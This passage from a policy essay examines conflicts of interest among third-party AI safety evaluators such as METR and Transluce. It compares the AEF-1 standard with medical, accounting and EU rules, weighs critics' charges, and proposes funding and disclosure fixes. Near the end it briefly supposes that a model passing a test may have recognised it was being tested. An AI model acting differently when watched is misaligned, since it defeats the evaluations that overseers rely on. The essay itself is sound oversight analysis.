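Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later found further evidence, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, that both reactions to disclosure lead advisers to give more biased advice. A direct replication, in which advisers recommended house prices, again found more biased advice with disclosure, but little or no effect on how recipients responded to the advice. When the researcher combined the original and new data, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

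Disclosure has worked better in experiments under other conditions. It reduced bias when recipients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and when recipients could punish bad advice. It also worked better in medical settings, where advisers have a strong norm of putting the patient first. Critics reply that some of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that an adviser was lying. The evidence on reputation is also mixed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, client ratings restrained self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure.

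Disclosure can also create social pressure. In six experiments, *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosure could make people trust advice less but feel more obliged to follow it, because they did not want to disappoint an adviser who had an interest in the outcome. An official who works with METR every month might feel this pressure, but someone reading a METR report at home is unlikely to.

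Readers of AI evaluations also have a harder task than people guessing the value of a jar of coins. Participants who received a disclosure knew that the adviser wanted a high guess. A reader who learns that METR's staff have strong social ties to AI company employees does not know how much to adjust for possible bias in the report, or even in which direction. No one can check the report afterwards against a known answer, as one could by counting the coins.

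These experiments do not show that METR's disclosures have made it more biased, since METR publishes for many readers, including experts who want to find its mistakes, and its staff do not earn more each time a reader believes them. But its disclosures only give readers a reason to be careful.

Disclosure may do more good before a conflict arises. In another experiment, advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. An evaluator that must publish the size of every large donation may similarly refuse one that would look bad. Disclosure can deter only ties that an evaluator can refuse, so it would not reduce METR's dependence on the companies for access.

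### What pooled funding and random assignment would need

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund for AI, similar to the one in Gujarat. Companies would have to contribute, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them in stages as they completed their work. Nobody would earn more for a favourable report or for finding more failures. People who own shares in a company, or whose close relatives do, would not take part in its evaluation.

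All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they work in a field that would gain from compulsory funding.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make similar proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for friendly auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI.

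A pooled fund would need legal force. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity for failing to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year, and some claimed that the rule did not apply to them. A voluntary fund would be even weaker. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about online content. Meta put an initial $130 million into an independent trust for the board, but the board depends on Meta to refill the trust.

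Illinois will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A 2026 California law creates an official status for evaluators but does not require any developer to use one. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months. Requiring an audit does not solve the problem seen in Gujarat if the company can still choose the auditor.

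Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can judge whether an advanced AI model might undermine human control. Suppose six are qualified to review a company, but two have sold it advice and one has an investor with a stake in a rival. The administrator would have to draw from the remaining three.

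Choosing at random among even three evaluators would help, because each would have a one-in-three chance of getting the next review whatever it wrote in the last one. But the company could still try to remove its harshest critic from the draw. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies object to an evaluator only if they could document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator could also draw individual reviewers from several organisations, which would make better use of the few specialists available.

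The evaluator chosen in the draw needs adequate access. A company could give one evaluator internal documents and long interviews, and give the next only a slow computer and brief contact with a press officer. The rules would have to set the minimum access before the draw, including which models and records the evaluator could examine and which staff it could interview. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes to an arbitrator whose decisions would be binding.

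Checking a random 20% of reviews would be too little in such a small field. An evaluator that completed five reviews a year would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one checked, but an evaluator that completed one would have a 20% chance. The administrator might have to check half of the reviews, and companies would have to share their secrets with a second team for each check.

The second team should form its own view before reading the first team's conclusions. If the teams got different results from the same repeatable test, the administrator could find out which had made a mistake, but two competent and honest teams might still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. The administrator therefore should not copy Gujarat's accuracy bonus for judgments about that risk, because evaluators would learn to predict the other team's opinion instead of giving their own.

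The cost would be manageable. Two reviews a year at each of six companies, at $2 million per review, would cost the fund $24 million a year, plus checks and administration. By comparison, Anthropic alone expects to put about $200 million a year into its work with Accenture. If the fee were too low, auditors could not afford to do the work properly, which was another problem in Gujarat.

METR and other nonprofits would also have to decide whether money from such a fund counts as company money. If they accepted it, they would depend less on donors but more on the administrator and on the politicians who could change its budget or replace its leaders. Multi-year budgets and fixed terms for the leaders would reduce the politicians' influence.

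Developers could test random assignment without waiting for a law. Two or three of them could agree on a list of acceptable evaluators and let an outside body draw one for each developer's next review. They would first need to agree on access and publication terms. The outside body should announce the result of the draw before the work begins, so that a developer that disliked the choice could still withdraw, but only publicly.

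## Disclosure rules for evaluators and the ties they miss

Pooled funding and random assignment would need new institutions and probably new laws, so for now most evaluators work under rules they wrote themselves. These rules vary so much that a tie which would keep someone off an evaluation at one organisation may need only a sentence of disclosure at another.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

The closest thing the field has to a common rulebook is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. It combines general requirements with a checklist, which METR filled in for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators helped write the standard that readers are supposed to judge them by. US accountants also largely regulated themselves until the scandals of the early 2000s, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board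 (PCAOB).

Clause 2.2 requires that the company whose system the evaluator tests has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Control is much narrower than influence. A company that supplied 30% of an evaluator's budget but had no say in running it might have a great deal of influence without control. The clause also refers to control that the company exercised, so an evaluator could argue that an investor with the power to replace the evaluator's board had not broken the rule if the investor never used that power.

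Clause 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, but very different policies can meet this requirement. For example, METR refuses gifts from the staff of frontier AI companies, while Transluce accepts them.

Clause 2.4 is the broadest, because it requires evaluators to disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. Numbered questions cover particular ties. One requires the evaluator to disclose any equity that the tested company or a competitor owns in it. Another covers staff who work on the evaluation and also work for the company or a direct competitor.

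Under a stricter rule, anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company, or has an immediate family member who does, should stay out of the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues credit this rule to a 2025 document by Stosz and colleagues, which is evidently AEF-1.

Outsiders can't easily check whether an evaluator has met these conditions. When Adan and colleagues used AEF-1 to study evaluation projects in Africa and joint testing exercises between countries, the contracts were secret, so they had to rely on what they could observe to judge independence. They also found that the standard didn't fit some of the projects perfectly, because it was meant for outside evaluations of a developer's system.

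### METR's test and Transluce's percentages

METR's policy relies more on a general test than on lists. The test is whether a fully informed outsider would trust the assessment less. Suppose an evaluator's sister works in sales at Anthropic. She owns no shares, and the evaluator has never worked there, so a checklist about shares and jobs would miss the tie. Under METR's test, the evaluator would have to consider whether a newspaper reader who learned about the sister would trust the assessment less. The test can catch almost any personal tie, including ones nobody anticipated when writing the policy.

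Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider. Someone whose friends mostly work at AI companies may find such friendships unremarkable, while a member of Parliament might find them alarming. The laboratory evidence also suggests that people badly underestimate how much a tie affects them. METR could instead describe the tie, without names, to ten people with no connection to the industry, and disclose it if even two or three said they would trust the report less.

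Transluce accepts more kinds of money than METR does, but it publishes more useful figures. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. Transluce may take money from AI developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, but it must publish the share of each year's revenue that comes from them. It must also disclose which evaluations developers paid for and whether it received free resources such as computing credits.

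In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as donations with no conditions on how Transluce spent it. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers that year, and it had not done any paid evaluations as of the policy's last update.

If every Anthropic donor had stopped giving after a harsh report, Transluce would have lost almost a third of its income. OpenAI has since chosen Transluce as one of its embedded assessors, although staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI's staff did. If these gifts had any effect, they would push Transluce to be more lenient on Anthropic and perhaps harsher on OpenAI.

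The policy lets a reader see this quickly, whereas METR's list of donors has no amounts. But the percentages don't show whether the money came from one founder, who could withdraw support quickly, or from forty engineers, who are unlikely to withdraw together. Transluce could publish the number of donors behind each percentage and say whether any of them is a senior executive. These details will matter more from spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be free to give away most of their shares.

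### The embedding letter and the rule for lead auditors

Embedded evaluators need additional rules because they work inside the company and depend on it every day. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated September 18, 2026, listed five conditions. More than 100 people initially signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators. These heads stood to gain, because the letter also called on every frontier company to embed evaluators.

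To keep embedded evaluation organisations independent, AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The evaluators should control their own reports and disclose and reduce possible conflicts.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. Accenture uses Claude heavily and helps other businesses adopt it, so it appears to fail the letter's condition on other commercial business. It meets Anthropic's own criteria more easily, because those rule out equity and dependence but not other business.

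The other conditions deal with pressures that no declaration of interests would remove:

- Companies should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process should have a time limit and should protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
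- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue after such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The condition on retaliation comes closest to solving the problem of future access, but the letter provides no way to enforce it. An evaluator could put the same terms into its contract and sue if the company broke them. The evaluator would still have to prove that the company ended the work because of the report rather than an ordinary change of plan.

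Share ownership is easier to regulate. In their January 2026 paper on auditing frontier AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that other team members disclose theirs. They also recommend conflict registers (running lists of staff interests) and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

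Their equity rule is more lenient than the one Kalkar and colleagues describe, which would keep every shareholder off the evaluation. One practical reason for leniency is that many qualified people have old shares in private companies that they can't yet sell. But a junior member with $3 million of shares could decide not to follow up a worrying test result, and the lead auditor might never hear of it. A team could reduce this risk by having someone without shares check the junior member's work.

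The word "direct" matters more now that Anthropic is publicly listed, because ordinary pension funds can buy its shares. Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 in an index fund and Anthropic makes up 2% of it. Her indirect stake is $4,000, and a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost her $400. Few people would change a finding for that. The conflict would be more serious if she held a specialist fund with a quarter of its money in Anthropic, although she would still hold no direct equity.

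### What medicine and accounting require

Medicine and accounting have had decades to find the gaps in their rules. Medical journals mostly rely on disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' standard form covers authors' financial ties over the previous 36 months. The journal *PNAS* goes back 48 months, as Bak-Coleman pointed out. The disclosure rules at *Nature* and its sister journals also cover jobs that authors expect to take.

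Look-back periods assume that a tie still matters for some time after it ends. Applying them to disclosure places little burden on an evaluator, because a person who discloses an old job can still do the work. If four of an evaluator's ten specialists left the same AI company within the past three years, the evaluator could meet a three-year disclosure rule by writing four sentences. Under a three-year ban, it would have to rely on the other six.

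Committees that write guidelines for doctors have stricter rules than journals. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to a company's competitors as well as to the company. A committee member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule, under which a former Anthropic engineer, for example, could explain how the company's monitoring works but would leave the judgment about risk to colleagues.

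US rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, make the researcher's employer responsible for handling disclosures. Researchers must tell their employer if payments from a publicly traded company over the past year and any shares in it are together worth more than $5,000. They must also disclose any shareholding in a company that isn't publicly traded. The rules cover the interests of spouses and dependent children, and researchers have 30 days to report a new interest.

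The university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, it has to manage the conflict and make the details public, either online or within five business days of a request. The same approach would suit AI evaluators, since staff could report all their holdings privately and readers would learn only about the relevant ones. It would still depend on the employer's judgment, and the employer may not want to lose a valuable researcher. The rules also cover researchers' interests but not the university's, so they would miss a donor's shares.

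Financial auditors face outright bans. The *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) paper points to the SEC's rules as a model, because they define which financial, employment and business relationships destroy an auditor's independence. They begin with a general test much like METR's, in which a reasonable investor who knew all the facts must be able to believe that the auditor is impartial. Specific bans then leave auditors much less to decide for themselves:

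- **Shares:** Members of the audit team may not own any shares in the client, and neither may their spouses, partners or dependants. The ban extends to the team's supervisors and to partners in the lead partner's office.
- **Loans:** They generally may not borrow from the client. One exception is a home mortgage that they took out before they joined the audit.
- **Past jobs:** Someone who used to work for the client may not audit the accounts for the period when they worked there.
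- **Business:** An auditor may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer, but may not have a direct business relationship with it.

The accounting profession's code adds rules on job offers and wider family. An auditor who discusses a job with the client must tell their firm and leave the audit until the talks end. A parent's or sibling's shares also count as a conflict if they are a large part of that relative's wealth and the auditor knows about them.

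Under rules like these, METR could pay the usual price for Claude, but free tokens for ordinary software work would be hard to justify. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic would have had to leave the assessment.

Gyges thought that social ties would probably disqualify METR under accountants' rules. The rules clearly cover a partner who still lives with the auditor. They don't specifically ban ties to a former housemate or an old friend, so those ties come under the general test. METR would therefore fail the accountants' standard more clearly on talks about jobs than on friendships.

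Accounting is an imperfect model because the client usually pays the auditor, the conflict that caused so much trouble in Gujarat. Bans are also practical in accounting because a large firm has enough people to replace an auditor within days, but an AI evaluator may have only one person who understands a particular system.

### Six criticisms of AEF-1

On December 3, 2026, Bak-Coleman complained that AEF-1 takes 19 pages where the medical editors need about one, that nearly all its 39 references are about AI, and that it uses none of the long literature on conflicts of interest. To show the result, he imagined the doll Raggedy Andy co-founding an AI company, giving his shares to his sister and leaving to start an evaluator. The company's investor funds the evaluator through a charity, and during an evaluation the sister offers Andy a better-paid job. No specific question in the checklist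 would reveal any of this.

He was right about recent jobs and job offers. The employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation, so someone who left a week earlier or will start a week later can truthfully answer "No". METR gave that answer in November although one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but it disclosed the talks in the same report, as clause 2.4's general duty seems to require. That duty can therefore fill the gap if an evaluator takes it seriously. METR's May checklist did not mention a staff member's recent job at OpenAI, which shows how easily an evaluator can answer only the specific question.

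Another gap is that clause 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors, so it would let OpenAI control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity that OpenAI owned, but the question about equity would not cover a contract worth most of the evaluator's income, which could give OpenAI the same power. Adding "or a direct competitor" to clause 2.2 would fix this. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's investment in Goodfire gave it control of the company.

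AEF-1's rule on family is better than the puppet story suggests, but still too narrow. It covers direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant, which leaves out Andy's sister. Accountants would count her shares if they were a large part of her wealth. Friends and former colleagues are harder to regulate, and established rules mostly leave them to general tests. AEF-1 could do the same by requiring staff to report close personal ties to anyone who works on the system under evaluation.

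Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access is correct, but it applies to any disclosure rule. Almost every evaluator hopes the company will invite it back. If they all had to disclose this, the same sentence would appear in every report and readers would soon skip it. It would be more useful for evaluators to disclose the terms of their access, including when the current agreement ends, who decides on renewal and whether the company has ever refused a request for access.

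Bak-Coleman's last criticism is that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Clause 2.2 applies to Anthropic but not to a foundation that owns Anthropic shares, and the ownership question covers equity in the evaluator, not the donor's investments. Medical journals require authors to name their funders but do not ask what shares those funders own. Bak-Coleman wants more from AI evaluators than medicine requires of its researchers, which is reasonable because a few donors support so many evaluators. An evaluator could ask each donor who provides more than 5% of its budget about stakes in the companies it tests, and publish the answers.

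The forum had already accepted that AEF-1 was incomplete. In its September letter, it called the standard one example of suitable terms and said that "far more work will be necessary". AEF-1's title also describes its conditions as minimum ones. This is a fair defence of a first version, but it doesn't excuse AEF-1's treatment of employment, since a look-back period was standard practice in medicine long before 2025.

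*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives a better argument against copying every strict rule. Waiting periods limit people's careers and could make evaluators even harder to recruit, and strict measures only work if there are enough evaluators to replace the excluded ones. According to the paper, proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts are therefore likely to be particularly important. This is a reason to let a former employee take part, but not to hide the former job from readers, because disclosure excludes nobody.

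### One evaluator with five ties

Suppose Maya Lund leads a nonprofit's assessment of Corvid, a fictional, publicly traded AI company. She owns $50,000 of Corvid shares. She worked at Corvid until two years ago and is now discussing a new job there. She knows that her brother has most of his savings in Corvid shares. A foundation with a large stake in Corvid provides 40% of the nonprofit's budget.

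The table shows how four sets of rules would treat each tie. The AEF-1 column covers only its specific rules, because the general duty in clause 2.4 could apply to all five ties if the evaluator thought them relevant.

| Lund's tie | AEF-1's specific rules | METR's outsider test | Medical journals | US financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own shares | Bars | Removes or discloses | Discloses | Bars |
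| Her old job | Misses | Discloses if outsiders would mind | Discloses | Bars only for accounts from her time there |
| Her job talks | Misses | Removes or discloses | Some journals disclose | Bars until talks end |
| Her brother's shares | Misses | Discloses if outsiders would mind | Usually misses | Bars |
| The donor's stake | Misses | Misses, because the test covers staff | Names the donor but misses the stake | No close equivalent |

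If Lund sold her shares the day before the assessment began, she would meet every specific AEF-1 rule in the table and keep her other four ties, though she might soon be working for Corvid. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, she could even keep the shares if she disclosed them and someone else led the assessment.

The best solution would combine several of these rules. Lund should step down as leader until the job talks end, and sell her shares if she wants to return. She should remain available in the meantime, because her old job lets her explain Corvid's systems to a colleague who makes the final judgments. She can't make her brother sell his shares, so the report should mention them if she stays involved. Her recusal wouldn't remove the foundation's conflict, so her employer should publish the 40% figure and the foundation's stake in every report on Corvid.

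A short statement would be enough, and it would tell readers far more than a page of boxes marked "No". It might say that a team member worked at Corvid until 2024 and has a sibling with a substantial stake in the company, that she advised on Corvid's systems but did not write the conclusions, and that a Corvid shareholder funds 40% of the evaluator's work.

### What the law requires

The US federal government still relies on voluntary promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. That leaves less than a month to find qualified auditors, which favours firms that already do business with the companies.

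Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These are the procedures a company uses to manage its own risks, so the standards may not settle who counts as an independent auditor. The companies will have chosen their auditors a month before the standards appear, so if the standards do include rules on independence, an auditor with close commercial ties may have to leave soon after starting.

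Congress is considering three main proposals, as Transformer described on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The third is a revised FRONTIER Act.

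Government evaluators would face much tougher conflict rules than METR's staff. It is already a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child, apart from exemptions such as small holdings of listed shares. The same law also covers the interests of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating a job. If Lund worked for the government, she would have to choose between the assessment and the job talks. This law would not cover her brother's shares, though separate ethics rules might keep her off the assessment.

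State laws mostly deal with whether outside evaluation happens, not with evaluators' ties. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to report how much those evaluators were involved. But California doesn't require developers to use an outside evaluator, and the Illinois audit requirement doesn't start until 2028.

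The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, meaning serious, large-scale harm. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

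The code leaves much room for argument about what "independent" means. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal and suggested changes to how it would score financial and management independence. The office published its views in October but said they might change.

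Scoring evaluators could suit a small field better than passing or failing them, because regulators could give a conflicted evaluation less weight instead of discarding it. But if the office added the scores together, a good score for management could hide a bad one for funding. It would be safer to publish each score separately and to fail evaluators automatically for some ties, such as ownership by the developer.

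Stricter rules apply when the European Commission appoints its own experts to evaluate a model. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with AI providers. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, going back at least twelve months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment, and the Commission can dismiss them if their circumstances change.

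These rules address two of the gaps in AEF-1 by covering past ties and ties to competitors. The Commission only has to take such ties into account, so they do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had argued in April that the draft's independence criteria needed strengthening. The rules are stricter for the EU's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office. Its members may not work for or have a contract with a provider during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

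The EU rules also weaken a tie that disclosure can't remove, the evaluator's dependence on the company for future access. The Commission can order a company to provide access to a model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the same access that employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are examining. An expert appointed by the Commission doesn't need the company's goodwill to be invited back. The expert may instead want another appointment from the Commission, which has to consider previous appointments when it judges independence.

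The article on independent experts doesn't require them to disclose later jobs, so an expert could finish evaluating a model and join its developer the following month without telling the Commission. Stricter rules apply to the outside advisers that a company facing a possible fine can send to read the Commission's confidential file. These advisers must tell the Commission if they join that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

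## How to weigh an evaluator cited in a policy debate

Even when an evaluator fully discloses its ties, readers still have to decide how much those ties should count. In September 2026, two critics looked at many of the same ties and made opposite charges against METR. Both were responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give teams such as METR lasting access close to what an employee has. Amodei compared these teams to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

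### The charge that evaluators are too close

Gyges accepted that METR is professional and candid but argued that it cannot act as a check on Anthropic. Bank supervisors work for the government and can have bankers sent to prison, but METR's staff would work among their friends, or their managers' friends, at a company that could end the arrangement at any time. Gyges also doubted that such a small organisation could even keep a record of what Anthropic, with its thousands of employees, was doing.

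Critics often call this kind of problem regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has won over its regulator. Gyges thought the term was too generous because METR was never a regulator. On this view, the greater danger is that lawmakers will think METR is already watching Anthropic and see less need for an inspector with legal powers.

The charge assumes both that friendship and dependence make METR's findings less critical than the evidence warrants, and that an outside body is a real check only if the company can't dismiss it.

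METR's critical reviews of Anthropic count against the first premise, though they don't rule out a mild bias. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to judging what models can do. That is probably true, but the companies benefit if others believe it. Gyges's evidence about money is weaker than the evidence about friendships. Gyges suspected that Coefficient's money had reached METR through RAND by a tacit understanding, and compared the arrangement to a "shell game", but admitted having no proof.

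The second premise is easier to defend, and METR has said something similar about itself. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was to develop the science of evaluations so that governments, companies and other outsiders could use its methods. But that statement concerned its early pilots, whereas Gyges complained that METR had not corrected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors in 2026.

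An evaluator without legal powers can still give information to people who have them. Anthropic's refusal to give Liam Byrne's committee the full November assessment supports Gyges's point about authority, but without METR the committee would have had much less to ask about.

### The charge that evaluators exaggerate the danger

Bass argued that METR belongs to a network that frightens the public about AI and then offers to regulate it. He called for Congress to investigate. The donor records offer little support for his claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but he could make a stronger version of his argument without that claim.

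In that version, nobody lies or takes orders. Investors in an AI company grow richer as it succeeds and give some of the money to people who already worry about AI. Some of those people run evaluators, and others write about the dangers. Bass says METR's funders also support the Tarbell Center, whose articles have appeared in *The Verge*, *Science* and *TIME*. As the company's shares rise, more money is available for warnings, so the public hears more of them whether or not the danger has grown. Lawmakers respond with expensive rules that a company as large as Anthropic can afford but a start-up can't.

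This charge holds only if regulation would benefit Anthropic, which depends on the rule. A costly licence might well favour the largest companies. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's November finding led some people in the field to call for rules against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more powerful AI on its own. Such a rule could hurt Anthropic badly, because METR had just reported how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It might instead help Anthropic if it took effect while Anthropic was ahead and kept other companies from catching up.

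Bass's argument also requires METR to protect Anthropic's share price while spreading fear about the technology Anthropic sells. The two aims are compatible if METR tells the public that AI is dangerous but Anthropic can be trusted with it. METR's October review did not do this. It agreed that the risk was low but called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which does not help the company look like the responsible choice.

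The largest gap in Bass's argument is that he describes how funding could increase the number of warnings without any change in the danger, then treats this as established. To show that it has happened, he would have to find evaluators' measurements that were too high, or compare the growth in warnings with the growth in what AI models can do. An evaluator whose funder benefits from warnings may publish more of them every year while the danger is also growing.

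### What reporters and legislators have asked

*'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reported that evaluators had told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, that they were cautious because they hoped AI companies would invite them back. She asked what they were avoiding saying. Her evidence is second-hand and she didn't name the evaluators, but they had little to gain by telling a legislator this.

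Bauer-Kahan was behind both California laws on AI auditors that the governor signed in September 2026. One sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors. According to a digest from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the register bill would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Those limits cover only employment, so they would not address the conflict of interest of an evaluator who doesn't want to work at the company but does want to test its next model.

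Even an evaluator with no ties to anyone would face the access restrictions that NPR examined at OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

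Replacing METR with another evaluator wouldn't necessarily remove the conflicts. Curi reported that Elon Musk had suggested American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, but a competitor has a reason to be harsh, or to go easy in return for the same favour. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack, who founded his own AI company. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for clients it wants to keep.

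### What a tie does to a finding

A chemist who owns shares in a water company can still measure lead correctly. If she publishes her samples and her method, other chemists can repeat the test, and after that her shares hardly matter. If the water company keeps the samples secret, readers have to trust her, so they need to know about the shares.

The direction of the tie also matters. Suppose a reader initially thinks a company's risk is equally likely to be high or low. One evaluator has no leaning, while another leans towards leniency and so warns of high risk less often, whether the risk is high or low. The table shows what the reader should believe after hearing from each. The numbers in the first two columns are invented, and the last two are calculated from them.

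| Evaluator | Warns when risk is high | Warns when risk is low | Chance of high risk after a warning | Chance of high risk after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Leans lenient | 50% | 3% | 94% | 34% |

For example, the lenient evaluator reassures the public in 50% of high-risk cases and 97% of low-risk ones, so the chance of high risk after its reassurance is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.97), or 34%. Its reassurance is much weaker evidence than the neutral evaluator's, but its warning is slightly stronger evidence because it rarely warns when the risk is low.

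A reader who ignored a lenient evaluator would miss its most useful reports, which are the critical ones. But a reader can only give those reports extra weight if they know which way the evaluator leans. If an evaluator has friends at the company and donors who fear AI, the reader may not know, and should give its unsupported judgments less weight whether they favor the company or criticize it.

### Shared beliefs

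Selling shares and refusing donations would not change what an evaluator's staff believe. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to apply for jobs testing it for catastrophic risks, and donors who share that fear are more likely to fund those jobs. As a result, nearly everyone in the office may agree, and a financial disclosure form would not reveal this because nobody there would profit from a particular finding.

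Shared beliefs can determine what an evaluator looks for. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained to Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often a model introduces security flaws into software, or how much its answers vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it gains from finding gaps in other people's, but anyone can check Syphard's complaint by reading what the evaluations cover. Shared beliefs can also affect how people read ambiguous results. A model that behaves well in a test may reassure one researcher and make another suspect that it recognised the test.

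Agreement among like-minded evaluators is also weaker evidence than it looks. If n evaluators are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) evaluators whose errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.6, five evaluators are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. When five groups that share donors, former colleagues and assumptions give a senator the same warning, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to five.

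A belief is not in itself a conflict of interest. A seismologist who expects an earthquake may have formed that view by studying the fault, and replacing her with someone who had no opinion would be absurd. Hiring could also select for either view of AI risk. An evaluator could end up with only staff who worry about it, and a contractor could hire only people who think it is hype.

Kalkar and colleagues warn of both "industry and ideological capture." They propose that lawmakers set the criteria and that evaluators not decide which risks call for regulation. This would limit evaluators' influence over the agenda, but evaluators would still have to decide whether a test result was worrying. Kalkar and colleagues leave the wider problem of political and ideological conflicts to further research.

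Before an assessment, each member of an evaluator's team could write down what they expect to find and which results would change their mind. The evaluator could publish these predictions anonymously with the report. It could also ask a qualified sceptic to interpret the same results, and publish any disagreement. Neither step requires staff to declare their politics, which an employer should be reluctant to ask them to do.

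### Five questions to ask

A reader who meets an evaluator's finding in a speech or a newspaper can work through these questions in a few minutes:

1. Which way would the evaluator's ties push? It is best to decide this before reading the conclusion, because afterwards almost any result can seem to confirm a suspicion.
2. Does the finding go against that push? If it does, it deserves more weight. The reader should also check whether the company disliked the finding, since some alarming results are good for business.
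3. How much of the evidence can outsiders see? The more they can check, the less the ties matter.
4. Has anyone without the tie repeated the work? Ten news stories about one report are still one finding.
5. What did the evaluator disclose before anyone asked? Openness deserves some credit, though it doesn't remove the tie.

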